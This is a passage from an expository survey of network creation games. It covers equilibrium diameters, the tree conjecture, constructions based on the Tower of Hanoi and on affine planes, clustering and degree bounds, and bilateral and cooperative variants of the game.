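where s is the largest number of agents within k steps of any one agent. If somebody is linked to a tenth of the network, the diameter is at most 66, however many agents there are. The conjecture of Alon and colleagues therefore holds for networks that have such a hub, and Nikoletseas and colleagues also proved it for very dense networks in which everyone has at least two links. Neither case is typical of large social networks. With a million agents and a best-connected agent with 1,000 links, the formula with k = 1 gives only about 6,000.

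### Long distances in the max version

The max version has equilibria with much longer distances. In one, from Alon and colleagues, agents sit on a grid whose opposite edges join up. They occupy the positions (i, j) where i + j is even, with i and j each running from 0 to 2k − 1. Each agent is linked to its four diagonal neighbours. One step changes both coordinates by 1, so the distance between two agents is the larger of their two coordinate differences, measured the shorter way round. There are 2k² agents, and each is at distance k from the agent farthest from it. With k = 707, there are 999,698 agents and the diameter is 707.

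An agent that adds a link is still k steps away from some other agent. Some agent always differs from it by k in one coordinate and from its new neighbour by at least k − 1 in the other, so the new link doesn't shorten the path to that agent. Deleting a link increases the largest distance to k + 1. No swap therefore helps, and the diameter grows in proportion to √n, much faster than the logarithmic growth of a small world.

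The distances in these examples are shorter when agents can consider changing more links at once. Alon and colleagues extend the grid to d coordinates, with a diameter of order n^(1/d), and show that no agent gains by changing up to d − 1 links at once. With three coordinates, a grid of 986,078 agents has a diameter of 79. If agents can consider changing about log n/log log n links at once, the diameter of these examples falls to order log n.

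In the unilateral max game, where agents can buy any set of links at price α each, the grid with k = 707 is not stable at α = 1, because an agent could buy four links, one to the middle of each quarter of the grid, and reduce its largest distance from 707 to about 355.

### Upper bounds for the unilateral max game

Demaine and colleagues introduced the unilateral max game and proved the first bounds for it. They showed that when the link price α is at least n, every equilibrium is a tree and its cost is at most twice the optimum. An agent that drops a link on a cycle can still reach the other end by going around the cycle, so its largest distance rises by at most the cycle's length minus 2. Every cycle in an equilibrium must therefore have at least α + 2 links, which is impossible when α ≥ n.

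Mihalák and Schlegel later lowered this threshold to a constant, 129, and Wang lowered it to 19. When the link price α is above 19, every equilibrium is a tree, however many agents there are. Wang's proof considers a part of the network that has cycles and stays connected when any one agent is removed. At prices above 5, agents in such a part must have at least 2.2 links within it on average. But its cycles are long, which keeps the average below 2 + 2/m, where m is (α − 1)/2 rounded up. Above 19, m is at least 10, so the average would have to be below 2.2, and no such part can exist. Wang also proved that the price of anarchy is at most 3 when α is above 19.

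Very low link prices are also well understood. Schlegel shows that if the link price α is at most n^(−ε) for a fixed positive ε, the price of anarchy is below 2 + (5/3)(4^m − 1), where m is now 1/ε rounded up. With a million agents and a link price of at most 0.001, ε is 1/2, so the bound is 27.

| Link price in the unilateral max game | Upper bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| below 2/(n − 2) | 2 |
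| up to n^(−ε), for a fixed ε | a constant that depends on ε |
| from there up to 19 | 2^O(√log n) |
| above 19 | 3 |

In 2012, Demaine and colleagues wrote that a constant bound for all prices "does not seem impossible". The third row was the only obstacle to such a bound, just as prices near n are in the sum game. The key to removing it was a type of network that Alon and colleagues had defined for another purpose.

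### Networks in which almost everyone is equally far away

A network is ε-distance-uniform if, for some fixed distance d, every agent is at distance exactly d from at least a share 1 − ε of all agents. The complete network is a trivial example, with d = 1.

Alon and colleagues arrived at this definition by considering a sum swap equilibrium with long distances. Because no new link shortens any agent's total distance to the others by more than 5n log₂ n, the distances from any agent to almost all others must lie within a narrow band, whose width is proportional to log n, around a typical value that is the same for every agent. They then add a link between any two agents within x steps of each other, which divides all distances by x and rounds them up. For example, if almost all distances lay between 9,950 and 10,050, x = 101 would turn them into 99 or 100. A slightly larger x can reduce the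 band to a single value.

Any sum swap equilibrium of large diameter thus yields a distance-uniform network whose diameter is smaller by a factor of only about log n, or log n × log log n if all the distances in the band must be equal. Alon and colleagues conjectured that networks with almost all distances equal to d or d + 1 have a diameter of at most a fixed multiple of log n. If this were true, sum swap equilibria would have a diameter of at most a fixed multiple of (log n)².

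Random networks make the conjecture plausible. In a typical one, each step away from a given agent reaches many times as many new agents as the step before. The last large step therefore reaches most of the network, so most agents are at the same distance, and the rapid growth keeps this distance logarithmic. Alon and colleagues also proved the conjecture for distance-uniform Cayley graphs of Abelian groups, a highly symmetric class, when ε is below 1/4.

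### The Tower of Hanoi

Lavrov and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2017 with a network based on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of k discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^k − 1 moves. The positions form a network if we link any two that are one move apart. In the ordinary puzzle, many positions are fewer than 2^k − 1 moves from every other position, so Lavrov and colleagues generalised the rules.

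The positions in their version are words of k letters in which no two adjacent letters are equal. There are two kinds of move:

- An adjustment changes the last letter.
- An involution takes the longest ending of the word in which two letters alternate, and exchanges those two letters throughout it. It turns CABAB into CBABA.

With four letters, one of which may not come first, this is the ordinary Tower of Hanoi with k discs.

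To change the first letter of a word, a player must first make the whole word alternate between two letters. The route from ABC to DEF is

ABC → ABD → ADB → ADA → DAD → DAE → DEA → DEF,

which takes seven moves, or 2³ − 1. It takes three moves to reach the alternating word ADA, one to reverse its letters and three to finish. The same plan works for any two words of length k and never needs more than 2^k − 1 moves.

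Two words of length k with no letter in common are at least 2^k − 1 moves apart. On a shortest route between the closest such pair, adjustments and involutions alternate, because two adjustments in a row could be merged into one and two involutions in a row cancel out. The route begins and ends with an adjustment, because an involution keeps the same letters, so dropping one from either end would give a closer pair. Deleting the last letter of every word on the route removes the adjustments and leaves a route between two words of length k − 1 with no common letter, in which each step comes from an involution. By induction, this route has at least 2^(k−1) − 1 steps, so the original route has at least that many involutions. It has one more adjustment than involutions, which makes at least 2^k − 1 moves in all. The base case, words of one letter, is obvious.

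When the alphabet is large, two random words of k letters rarely share a letter, so almost all pairs are exactly 2^k − 1 apart. Words of 10 letters from an alphabet of about 10,000 give a network of about 10^40 positions. From each position, at least 99% of the others are exactly 1,023 steps away, although log₂ n is only about 133. Each extra letter doubles the distance, while the logarithm of the number of words grows much more slowly. Lavrov and colleagues also proved a matching upper bound, so when ε is at most 1/log n, no distance-uniform network of the same size can have a much larger distance between most pairs.

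This left the conjecture about equilibria without its intended proof but didn't refute the conjecture. Every sum swap equilibrium with long distances yields a distance-uniform network, but such a network need not come from an equilibrium. Some of the Hanoi networks are certainly not equilibria themselves, because when the alphabet is relatively small, their distances grow like 2 to the power of a multiple of log n/log log n, which eventually exceeds the upper bound for any sum swap equilibrium.

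### A max equilibrium with growing distances

In September 2026 Schlegel turned Hanoi networks into Nash equilibria of the unilateral max game at α = 1. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the proofs, and Schlegel checked them. The smallest case uses the 39 × 38 = 1,482 words of two different letters from an alphabet of 39. Each word is one move away from 38 others, and words that share no letter are 3 moves apart.

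The construction changes this network in two stages. The first builds the network's double cover, which has two copies of every word, marked 0 and 1, and links copy 0 of a word to copy 1 of each word one move away. Every link joins agents with different marks, so two agents with the same mark are an even number of steps apart. Copies of words without a common letter are 3 steps apart if their marks differ and 4 if they are the same.

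The second step puts a middle agent on each of the 56,316 links, which doubles these distances to 6 and 8. With the 2,964 word agents, there are now 59,280 agents. Each middle agent buys both of its links, and the word agents buy none. If we count the letters of both neighbouring words as a middle agent's letters, two middle agents with no common letter are 8 steps apart, and a word agent and a middle agent with no common letter are 7 steps apart. Every agent's largest distance to another agent is 8.

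The size of the alphabet is what makes the network stable. No agent has more than 4 letters, so an agent and any 8 new neighbours use at most 36 of the 39. The three unused letters are enough to find agents of every kind that share no letter with any of them and are therefore far from them all. (Buying more than 8 links never pays, because the links alone cost too much.)

A word agent pays for no links, so its cost is 8. Suppose it buys t ≥ 1 links. Some word agent with its own mark shares no letter with it or its new neighbours. That agent was 8 steps from the buyer and is at least 6 steps from every new neighbour, so it is still at least 7 steps from the buyer. The buyer's new cost is at least t + 7, which is at least 8.

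A middle agent has a total cost of 10, including 2 for its links. If it has only one link, some agent is 8 steps from its single neighbour and so 9 steps from the middle agent, which makes its cost at least 1 + 9 = 10. If it has two or more links, to any agents, some other middle agent is at least 7 steps from all its neighbours and so at least 8 steps from it, which makes its cost at least 2 + 8 = 10. No agent can gain by changing its links, so the network is a Nash equilibrium.

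The general construction uses words of k letters and gives a diameter of 2^(k+1). The alphabet has a = 2k(2^(k+1) + 1) + 3 letters, and there are (a + 1) × a × (a − 1)^(k−1) agents.

| Word length k | Agents n | log₂ n | Diameter | Total cost relative to a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59,280 | 15.9 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 120,382,080 | 26.8 | 16 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.35 × 10^12 | 40.3 | 32 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 7.7 × 10^16 | 56.1 | 64 | 22.0 |
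| 6 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 74.2 | 128 | 43.3 |

The diameter doubles from row to row, while log₂ n grows roughly as k². The diameter therefore grows as 2^√(log₂ n), up to lower-order terms in the exponent, and the price of anarchy grows with it. The known upper bound has 2√(log₂ n) in the exponent, so at α = 1 only the factor of 2 in the exponent is unsettled.

Equilibria of the max game are therefore not small worlds in general. But the diameter in this family first exceeds log₂ n at k = 5, where the number of agents is about ten million times the world's population. At 120 million agents, the diameter is only 16. The theorem rules out a logarithmic bound that holds for all n, but it gives no reason to expect long distances in networks of realistic size.

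The equilibria also depend on some agents being indifferent to buying another link. A word agent can reduce its largest distance from 8 to 7 by buying a link to any word agent with the opposite mark, but this gain of 1 equals the price of the link. At a price of 0.99 it would buy the link, and the network would no longer be an equilibrium. The proof also fails at prices above 1, because a middle agent that gives up one link then saves more than 1, while the proof guarantees only that its largest distance rises by 1. Schlegel leaves open which other prices allow the price of anarchy to grow without limit.

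### The sum game near α = n

If we divide all costs in the sum game by n, a link price of n becomes 1, which is the price in Schlegel's construction. On this scale, the known upper bounds for the sum and max games match. In both, the price of anarchy is constant when the link price is at most n^(−ε), and also when it is above a constant threshold, where every equilibrium is a tree. This threshold is 19 in the max game and 2 in the sum game, the latter from Dippel and Vetta's *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture*. Between these two ranges, the general upper bound in both games is 2^O(√log n).

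The equilibria do not carry over, because a change can affect the average distance without affecting the largest distance, and vice versa. If a middle agent in the network of 59,280 drops one of its two links, its largest distance rises, which is enough to deter it in the max game. But it is no farther than before from most of the other middle agents, who make up 95% of the network, so its average distance rises by much less than 1. In the sum game at α = n, a link costs as much as a full step of average distance, so the agent would drop it.

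Schlegel regards the sum game at prices proportional to n as the most important open case. Nobody has constructed equilibria for this case whose price of anarchy grows with n, and no newer result had appeared by early December 2026.

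## How many links and triangles do these equilibria have?

Real networks have short distances, many triangles, and some nodes with far more links than others. In the unilateral sum game, equilibrium networks face tight limits on triangles when links are expensive, but for most link prices they can vary widely in how many triangles they have and how evenly their links are distributed.

### Triangles need cheap links

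Three agents who are all linked to one another form a triangle. If an agent drops a triangle link that it pays for, it can still reach the other end through the third agent, so its distance to each of the other n − 1 agents grows by at most 1. When the link price α is above n − 1, the agent gains by dropping the link, so no equilibrium contains a triangle and the clustering coefficient is 0.

*On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game* (Bilò and Lenzner, 2017) halves this threshold. Call the corners of a triangle u, v and w. If u drops its link to v, it moves away only from the agents who are closer to v than to either other corner. Each corner has such a group, which includes the corner itself. Let w be the corner with the largest group, and consider the link between u and v. Its buyer needs it only to reach the group at the other end, which is no larger than w's group. These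 two groups don't overlap and neither contains the buyer, so the link is worth at most (n − 1)/2 to its buyer. When α is above (n − 1)/2, every equilibrium therefore has a clustering coefficient of 0.

With five agents the threshold is 2, and an equilibrium at exactly that price can contain a triangle. Suppose A and B each pay for a link to their own leaf, A also pays for a link to B, and C pays for links to A and B. Each link of the triangle reduces its buyer's total distance by exactly 2, so nobody gains by dropping one, and the clustering coefficient is 1/3. Albers and colleagues report equilibria with triangles for every whole-number price below n/2.

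In a large network, a link price α of n/2 is equivalent to half a step in an agent's average distance to the others. At higher prices, agents will not keep a link just to close a triangle. When α is between 1 and n/2, equilibria can contain triangles but need not, because the star, which has no triangles, is stable at every α of at least 1. The game forces clustering only when α is below 1, where the complete network is the sole equilibrium.

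Many of the equilibria with triangles are also fragile. In the family of linked hubs, each hub and its leaves form a group of exactly α agents. A leaf would buy a link to a second hub if the price were slightly lower, and a hub would drop its link to another hub if the price were slightly higher. Albers and colleagues call an equilibrium transient if agents can leave it through a series of changes, each at no cost to the agent who makes it. They prove that for α above 1, an equilibrium with triangles is transient if every longer cycle has a link cutting across it. Both the linked hubs and the five-agent example meet this condition.

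### A robust equilibrium with high clustering

Albers and colleagues also used a finite affine plane, a structure from geometry, to find equilibria that contain triangles and are not fragile. For a prime q, the plane is a grid of q² points whose coordinates run from 0 to q − 1. All arithmetic is modulo q, so q − 1 is followed by 0. The equations y = mx + b and x = c define q² + q lines of q points each. Any two points lie on exactly one common line, and each line has q − 1 parallels, which share no points with it.

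Every point and every line is an agent. A point has a link to each line that contains it, and parallel lines have links to each other. No two agents are more than 2 steps apart:

- two points share a line;
- two lines that are not parallel share a point;
- a point that is not on a given line is on one of its parallels.

An extra link therefore reduces its buyer's total distance by only 1. Dropping a link increases that total by much more, because there is only one shortest path between any two agents. A line that drops its link to a parallel line becomes one step farther from that line and from each of its q points, so its total distance rises by q + 1. Dropping any other link adds even more to its buyer's total. Albers and colleagues show that, for q above 10 and a suitable division of the payments, any change an agent makes leaves it strictly worse off whenever α is between 1 and q + 1.

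The parallels of a line are all linked to one another, which gives each line a clustering coefficient of nearly 1/4 when q is large. The points have a coefficient of 0, so the average is about 1/8. With q = 101 there are 20,503 agents. For this number of agents and α = 101, the star is also an equilibrium, and so is a network of 203 linked hubs with 100 leaves each.

| 20,503 agents, α = 101 | Diameter | Links per agent | Clustering | Clustering in a random network with as many links | Total cost relative to the star |
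|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | one agent has 20,502, the rest have 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Linked hubs | 3 | 203 hubs have 302, 20,300 leaves have 1 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 1.49 |
| Affine plane | 2 | 10,201 points have 102, 10,302 lines have 201 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 1.18 |

The affine plane is a small world in the stronger sense, with short distances and about 17 times the clustering of a comparable random network. So an equilibrium network of self-interested agents in the classical game can be highly clustered. But it is hard to see how 20,503 people would arrange themselves into an affine plane, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect it rather than the star.

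### The tree conjecture

Albers and colleagues built these planes to refute a conjecture by Fabrikant and colleagues that, above some constant link price, every non-transient equilibrium is a tree. Fabrikant and colleagues had found only one equilibrium with cycles in their constructions and experiments, the Petersen graph, in which ten agents have three links each, and it is transient. If the conjecture were true, all non-transient equilibria above that price would, as trees, have no triangles, an average of just under two links per agent, and a total cost at most five times the optimum.

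The planes are counterexamples at any constant price, because q can be arbitrarily large. The Petersen graph is the plane with q = 2. Researchers then revised the conjecture to say that every equilibrium is a tree when α > n.

The price threshold in the revised conjecture can hardly be lowered, because *Tree Nash Equilibria in the Network Creation Game* (Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Müller, 2013) gives equilibria with cycles at α = n − 3. For example, take 13 agents at α = 10. Two hubs pay for links to four leaves each, and three middle agents each pay for links to both hubs. A middle agent spends 20 on links and has distances totaling 22, for a total cost of 42. With a single link, it would spend 10 and have distances of at least 32, so its total cost would be no lower. A leaf that buys a link to the other hub pays 10 and reduces its distances by 10, so it doesn't gain either. The network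 is an equilibrium, and any two middle agents form a cycle of four links with the hubs. Bilò and Lenzner prove that cycles of four links cannot occur once α is above n − 2.

Albers and colleagues proved that every equilibrium is a tree when α is at least about 12n log₂ n. Mihalák and Schlegel lowered this threshold to a constant multiple of n, and later papers, including Àlvarez and Messegué's *Network Creation Games* (2017), have reduced the constant.

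| Source | Every equilibrium is a tree above | For a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Albers and colleagues | 12n log₂ n | 240 million |
| Mihalák and Schlegel | 273n | 273 million |
| Mamageishvili and colleagues | 65n | 65 million |
| Àlvarez and Messegué | 17n | 17 million |
| Bilò and Lenzner | 4n − 13 | 4 million |
| *An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* | 3n − 3 | 3 million |
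| Dippel and Vetta | 2n | 2 million |

(At a million agents, 273n is still higher than 12n log₂ n. It becomes the better bound at about seven million.)

### Who pays for a cycle?

The recent proofs focus on minimal cycles. A cycle is minimal if, for any two of its agents, it contains a shortest path between them. The shortest cycle in a network is always minimal, since a shortcut across it would create a shorter cycle. An equilibrium without minimal cycles is therefore a tree.

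When α is above 2(n − 1), each agent on a minimal cycle in equilibrium pays for exactly one of the cycle's links. To prove this, suppose that an agent v pays for both of its links on the cycle, and let u be the agent who pays for the link opposite v. No shortest path from v needs that link, because v can reach its two ends by going opposite ways around the cycle. The next step is to consider two changes.

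- Agent u could replace the opposite link with a link to v. It would then be at most one step farther from everyone than v is now. Since u does not gain from this, its distances sum to at most n − 1 more than v's.
- Agent v could drop both of its links on the cycle and buy one to u. It would be at most one step farther from everyone than u is now, and it would save α. Since v does not gain either, its distances sum to at most u's plus n − 1 − α.

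Adding the two inequalities gives α ≤ 2(n − 1), a contradiction. So no agent pays for two of the cycle's links. Since the cycle has the same number of links and agents, each of its agents pays for one. We can number them so that each pays for the link to the next, which makes the cycle directed.

This helps to show that cycles must be long. Take a shortest cycle that is directed, with c links, and any agent z in the network. Around the cycle, the distance to z changes by at most 1 at each step and ends where it started, so it falls on at most half of the steps. An agent on the cycle needs its own link to reach z only if the next agent is closer to z. So at most half of the agents on the cycle need the links they pay for to reach any given z.

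It follows that some agent on the cycle needs its link for at most n/2 of the n agents. If it dropped the link, it could go round the other way, which adds at most c − 2 steps to each of these distances. In equilibrium the added distance must be at least α, so (c − 2) × n/2 ≥ α, or

c ≥ 2α/n + 2.

Mamageishvili and colleagues prove the same bound for every link price. They consider an agent that pays for both of its links on the cycle, replace both with one link to another agent on the cycle, and average over the possible choices.

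The shortest cycle has at least 7 links when α is above 2n, and at least 22 when α = 10n. Using a simpler bound, Albers and colleagues showed that when α is above 12n log₂ n, every cycle has more than 12 log₂ n links. Opposite agents on a shortest cycle would then be at least 6 log₂ n steps apart. But Albers and colleagues also showed that all distances are below 6 log₂ n in an equilibrium whose cycles are all this long, so there can be no cycles.

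Dippel and Vetta reach 2n by counting links. Suppose an equilibrium has a cyclic part, meaning a largest possible group of three or more agents that stays connected when any one of them is removed. Let m be its number of agents and r the agent in it with the lowest sum of distances. Shortest paths from r use m − 1 of the links in the cyclic part, and we call the other x links extra. Each link has two ends, so the agents' link counts within the cyclic part add up to 2(m − 1) + 2x.

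Dippel and Vetta show that the sum would have to be larger than 2(m − 1) + 2x. Everyone in the cyclic part has at least two links there. Of an agent who pays for an extra link and the next two agents on its path to r, at most one can have only two links, since otherwise one of them could gain, for instance by swapping a link for one to r. Each extra link thus comes with at least two agents who have more than two links. These groups of three sometimes overlap, but too rarely to bring the sum down to that value. An equilibrium at α above 2n therefore has no cyclic part.

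### The gap between n and 2n

Below 2n, minimal cycles may no longer be directed, which Dippel and Vetta call a natural limit of their approach. In September 2026, Schlegel still gave 2n as the best known threshold and noted that nobody has shown it to be the lowest possible.

A counterexample to the revised conjecture would have to satisfy several conditions. Mamageishvili and colleagues show that when α is at least n, an equilibrium with cycles must have more than one, each with at least 6 links. When α is above 1.3n, each cycle must have at least 11 links. Àlvarez and Messegué (2019) show in *On the Price of Anarchy for High-Price Links* that when α is above n(1 + ε), for a fixed positive ε, the cyclic part contains at most a fixed number of agents, however large the network is.

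Their proof compares two bounds on the average number of links in the cyclic part. The upper bound approaches 2 as the cyclic part grows, while the lower bound stays above 2, so the cyclic part cannot be large. They also show that the diameter of the whole network exceeds that of the cyclic part by at most 250, which gives a simpler proof that the price of anarchy is constant in this range. Wang points out that this does not settle the tree conjecture, since a network with even a small cyclic part is not a tree. The remaining gap does not affect clustering, because triangles are already impossible above (n − 1)/2.

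### How many links can an agent have?

In equilibrium, there is a limit to how many links an agent buys beyond those needed to keep the network connected. Let r be the agent with the lowest sum of distances, and take a shortest-path tree rooted at r. Suppose an agent pays for k links outside the tree. It could drop them all and buy one link to r, which would save (k − 1)α and leave it at most one step farther from everyone than r is. Its total distance would grow by at most n − 1, so k is at most 1 + (n − 1)/α. Albers and colleagues state this bound with (n − 1)/α rounded down.

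With a million agents and α = 100,000, nobody buys more than 10 links outside the tree, and the average number of links per agent is below 22. When α is at least the number of agents, the average is below 4. In the affine plane with 20,503 agents, the upper bound on the average at α = 101 is 408, and the actual average is 152.

Àlvarez and Messegué proved a related bound in 2020 for all the links on cycles that an agent buys, whether or not they belong to the tree. In every equilibrium whose diameter exceeds some constant, the number of such links an agent buys is at most the larger of 2n/α + 6 and a constant R. They point out that a hub in the family of linked hubs can buy n/α − 1 of them, so the bound has the right order of magnitude. However, the linked hubs have a diameter of 3, so this example does not show that equilibria with larger diameters can come close to the bound.

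These results limit the links an agent buys on cycles, but an agent can also receive links that others pay for. In a star, which is an equilibrium at any price of at least 1, the centre has n − 1 links and may have paid for none of them. At low prices, some agent must have fairly many links. Demaine and colleagues showed that more than n/(2α) agents lie within two steps of any agent, so with a million agents and α = 100, some agent has at least 71 links.

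Between these limits, the degree distribution can vary widely. In the affine plane, no agent has even twice as many links as another, while in the star one agent has thousands of times as many as each of the others.

This freedom remains when links are expensive, even though every equilibrium at a link price above 2n is a tree. Suppose one agent, the centre, pays for links to several hubs, and each hub pays for links to one or more leaves. Nobody can drop a link without cutting someone off. The most valuable new link runs from a leaf to the centre or to another hub. A link to the centre saves the leaf at most n, and a link to another hub saves it 2 for each agent in that hub's group, which is less than 2n. The network is therefore an equilibrium at any price of 2n or more, however the leaves are divided among the hubs. The hubs can all have the same number of links, or their link counts can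 follow a power law.

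## When do rational agents build networks with long distances?

In the unilateral sum game, distances are short because an agent that is far from a large group can buy a link into the middle of it. This works only if the agent at the other end cannot refuse, the link is possible, and the buyer has the budget for it and knows the group exists. Computer scientists have studied games in which one of these conditions fails, and each game has at least one version in which equilibrium distances can grow like a power of the number of agents, n.

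### When the other end can refuse

In the bilateral game of Corbo and Parkes, both ends must agree to a link and each pays α. Demaine and colleagues found long stable networks in this game. Each network consists of several equally long lines of agents that meet at a central agent. With 200 lines of 49 agents, the network has 9,801 agents, and the outer ends of two lines are 98 steps apart.

This network is pairwise stable at α = 5,000. No agent will drop a link, because that would cut it off from somebody. If agents a and b added a link, with a at least as close to the centre as b, then a would get closer only to agents in b's arm, because the link gives it no shortcut to the centre or to any other arm. There are at most 49 such agents, all within 98 steps of a, so a would save less than 49 × 98 = 4,802. This is below α, so a refuses the link. By the same argument, a network with arms of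 d agents is stable whenever α is above 2d².

A link between the centre and the agent at the end of an arm would save the end agent more than 468,000, because it would bring that agent 48 steps closer to the centre and to the 9,751 agents in the other arms. The link would save the centre only 600, since it would shorten the centre's paths only to the outer half of that arm. The rules of the game do not let the end agent pay the centre's share of the link's cost.

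A more careful count lowers the stability threshold from 2d² to d². The agent closer to the centre saves most when both agents are at the ends of their arms, where it saves 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2d − 1) = d². At α = 5,000 the arms can therefore be 70 agents long, which gives a diameter of 140. This is almost the longest possible, because two agents 142 steps apart would each save at least 71² = 5,041 on the path between them and would both agree to a link. The single-path argument that limits the diameter to about 2√α still holds when links require both agents' consent, because the two ends of a path gain equally from a link.

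The unilateral proof's argument about neighbourhoods fails in the bilateral game. For a million agents at α = 900, the diameter is at most 6 in the unilateral game. In the bilateral game, 34,483 arms of 29 agents each make a stable network of 1,000,008 agents with a diameter of 58. The unilateral proof starts by showing that every agent has at least 556 agents within two steps, but the agent at the end of an arm has only three, counting itself. It reaches the rest of the network through a single gateway agent two steps away. In the unilateral game, it would buy a link to this gateway and save about a million. In the bilateral game, the gateway would also have to pay 900 for the link and would save only 1.

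Demaine and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy is on the order of the smaller of √α and n/√α, which matches an upper bound from Corbo and Parkes. In the network of 9,801 agents, the average distance is about 50 and the total cost is 16.8 times that of the star. For a fixed link price α, the diameter stays bounded as n grows, so very long distances require a price that rises with n. The price of anarchy is largest when α is near n. At α = 1,000,000, 1,001 arms of 999 agents form a stable network of 1,000,000 agents with a diameter of 1,998.

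In the max game, stable networks can have long distances even at low link prices. Three arms of 333 agents, joined at a central agent, form a network of 1,000 agents with a diameter of 666, and this network is pairwise stable at any positive link price. For any new link, consider the end closer to the centre, or either end if they are equally close. At least one arm contains neither end of the link. No agent is farther away than the last agent in that arm, and the link does not shorten the path to it. The closer agent therefore gains nothing from the link and refuses to pay for it. The third arm is necessary because two arms would form a line, whose ends would both benefit from a link at low prices. Demaine and colleagues show that the price of anarchy in this game is of the order of n/(α + 1) for α up to n, and at most 2 above that.

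Consent also makes cycles possible at very high link prices. In a ring of 1,000 agents, which has a diameter of 500, dropping a link adds 249,500 to an agent's total distance, while the best new link saves about 125,000. The ring is pairwise stable at any price between these values. In the unilateral game, by contrast, every equilibrium is a tree once α is above 2,000. *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation* (Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues, 2022) proves that a ring of any size remains stable at some prices of this order even if agents can form coalitions of any size. Despite its long distances, the ring costs only about 1.6 times as much as the star at α = 200,000, because links account for most of the cost of both.

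Corbo and Parkes conjectured that every equilibrium network of the unilateral game is also pairwise stable in the bilateral game, but Friedrich and colleagues disproved this. The unilateral equilibrium of 13 agents at α = 10, in which three middle agents each pay for links to two hubs, shows why the conjecture fails. In the bilateral game, each hub would also have to pay 10 for each link to a middle agent. Dropping one of these links would save the hub 10 and lengthen only one of its distances, from 1 to 3, so the network is not pairwise stable.

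### Small coalitions

A game that requires agreement leads to worse networks than one in which agents act alone. This may seem odd, but Friedrich and colleagues point out that pairwise stability allows very little cooperation, since the only thing two agents can do together is add a link. They studied what happens when agents can do more together, mainly in tree networks.

| What agents can do | Price of anarchy for trees |
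|---|---|
| Drop a link, or add one by agreement | order of √α or n/√α, whichever is smaller |
| Swap a link for another, if the new neighbour agrees | order of log α |
| Change any number of their own links, if all new neighbours agree | at most 4 for α up to √n; order of log α when α is well above √n |
| Make any change in coalitions of two | order of log α |
| Make any change in coalitions of three | at most 25 |

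(The bounds that grow with α apply to prices well below n². For prices of the order of n² or more, the price of anarchy is constant in any case.)

Swaps alone are enough to break up the long arms. In the network of 9,801 agents, the centre can replace its link to the first agent of an arm with a link to the 25th. This lowers the centre's total distance to that arm from 1,225 to 649 without increasing the number of links it pays for. The 25th agent pays 5,000 for the new link but saves more than 234,000 because it is 24 steps closer to the centre and all the other arms. The first agent of the arm is much worse off, since it is now 25 steps from the centre, but the swap does not need its consent.

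In a tree where no such swap is worthwhile, the middle of every branch must lie close to the branch's top. Moving down the tree therefore quickly leads to branches half the size, and the depth can grow only logarithmically. Measured from the agent with the lowest total distance, Friedrich and colleagues find a depth of at most

2 + (1 + 2α/n) × log₂ α.

With a million agents at α = 900, every agent is within 11 steps of the best-placed agent, compared with 29 in the network of arms. Some trees reach logarithmic depth. For example, if many binary trees of suitable size are attached to one centre, no agent can find a swap that its new neighbour would accept.

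Coalitions of three can improve such trees. A deep agent wants a link to somebody higher up, but the higher agent would have to pay α to get closer to only a small branch. In a coalition of three, the higher agent can replace a link instead of adding one. Suppose two deep branches hang from the same agent. The coalition consists of x, fairly high in one branch, z, well below x, and z′, deep in the other branch. Agent x replaces its link to the next agent down with a link to z, and z also links to z′. Both deep agents come much closer to the centre, which more than makes up for the cost of their new links. Agent x pays no more than before. It moves away from some agents below it but gains a shortcut into the other branch.

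This swap could still leave x worse off if its own branch is much larger than the other. In that case, the mirror-image swap, led by x's counterpart in the smaller branch, benefits every member of its coalition. So in a tree that is stable against coalitions of three, no agent has two deep branches below it. Most agents must then be close to the centre, relative to the link price, and the price of anarchy is at most 25. Stability against coalitions of two does not guarantee this, because the only useful moves for two agents in a tree are adding, dropping and swapping single links.

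Nobody has extended the result for coalitions of three to networks with cycles. For general networks, Friedrich and colleagues have bounds only under the assumption that coalitions of any size can form, up to the whole population. If there is a network in which every agent has a cost of at most C, then every stable network must also have some agent with a cost of at most C, because otherwise all agents would be better off switching to the first network. This agent's total distance to the others is then small, which is enough to limit the cost of the whole network.

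The comparison networks are trees in which each agent has the same number of agents below it, so no agent has many links or is far from the others. For α up to n^(1−ε), this gives a price of anarchy of at most 3 + 2/ε. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 23, whereas the theorem for the unilateral game gives about 275,600. For α of at least n log₂ n the bound is 5, and for α between these two ranges it grows slightly more slowly than log n. It is hard to imagine a million agents negotiating a new network together, so the result for coalitions of three would be more useful if it also held for networks other than trees.

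Cooperation helps less when links have different lengths. *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand, 2025) studies a bilateral game in which each end pays α times the length of a link and distances are sums of lengths. If the lengths are arbitrary, the price of anarchy can be as high as α + 1 even when all agents can act as one coalition. Large coalitions do help if no direct link is longer than a detour, as with distances on a map. For α up to n, the price of anarchy is then on the order of α under pairwise stability, but only √α with coalitions of any size. At α = 10,000, these are roughly 10,000 and 100.

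The bounds that Gawendowicz and colleagues prove do not quite establish their conclusion that agents need to propose new links jointly, rather than just agree to one agent's proposals. When one agent proposes changes to its own links and the new neighbours only accept or refuse, the price of anarchy is only known to lie between the order of √α and α + 1, so consent alone might be just as good as joint proposals.

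### Sharing the price of a link

The end agent in the network of arms would be willing to pay both shares of a link to the centre, and the game studied in *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* allows this. Any agent may contribute to any link, even one between two other agents, and the link exists if the contributions reach α. A network is in equilibrium if no group of agents would benefit from changing its contributions to any single link.

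This restores the neighbourhood argument and strengthens it. A group of Y agents who all gain equally from a link can together pay Y times as much for it as a single buyer. If everyone has at least Y agents within k steps, then either some agent has more than half the network within 4k + 2 steps or everyone has at least Y² × n/α agents within 5k + 3 steps. For α up to a fixed multiple of n, repeating this argument limits the diameter to the order of (log₂ n)^2.32. The exponent is log₂ 5 because the radius grows about fivefold in each round while the bound on the number of agents is squared, up to a constant factor.

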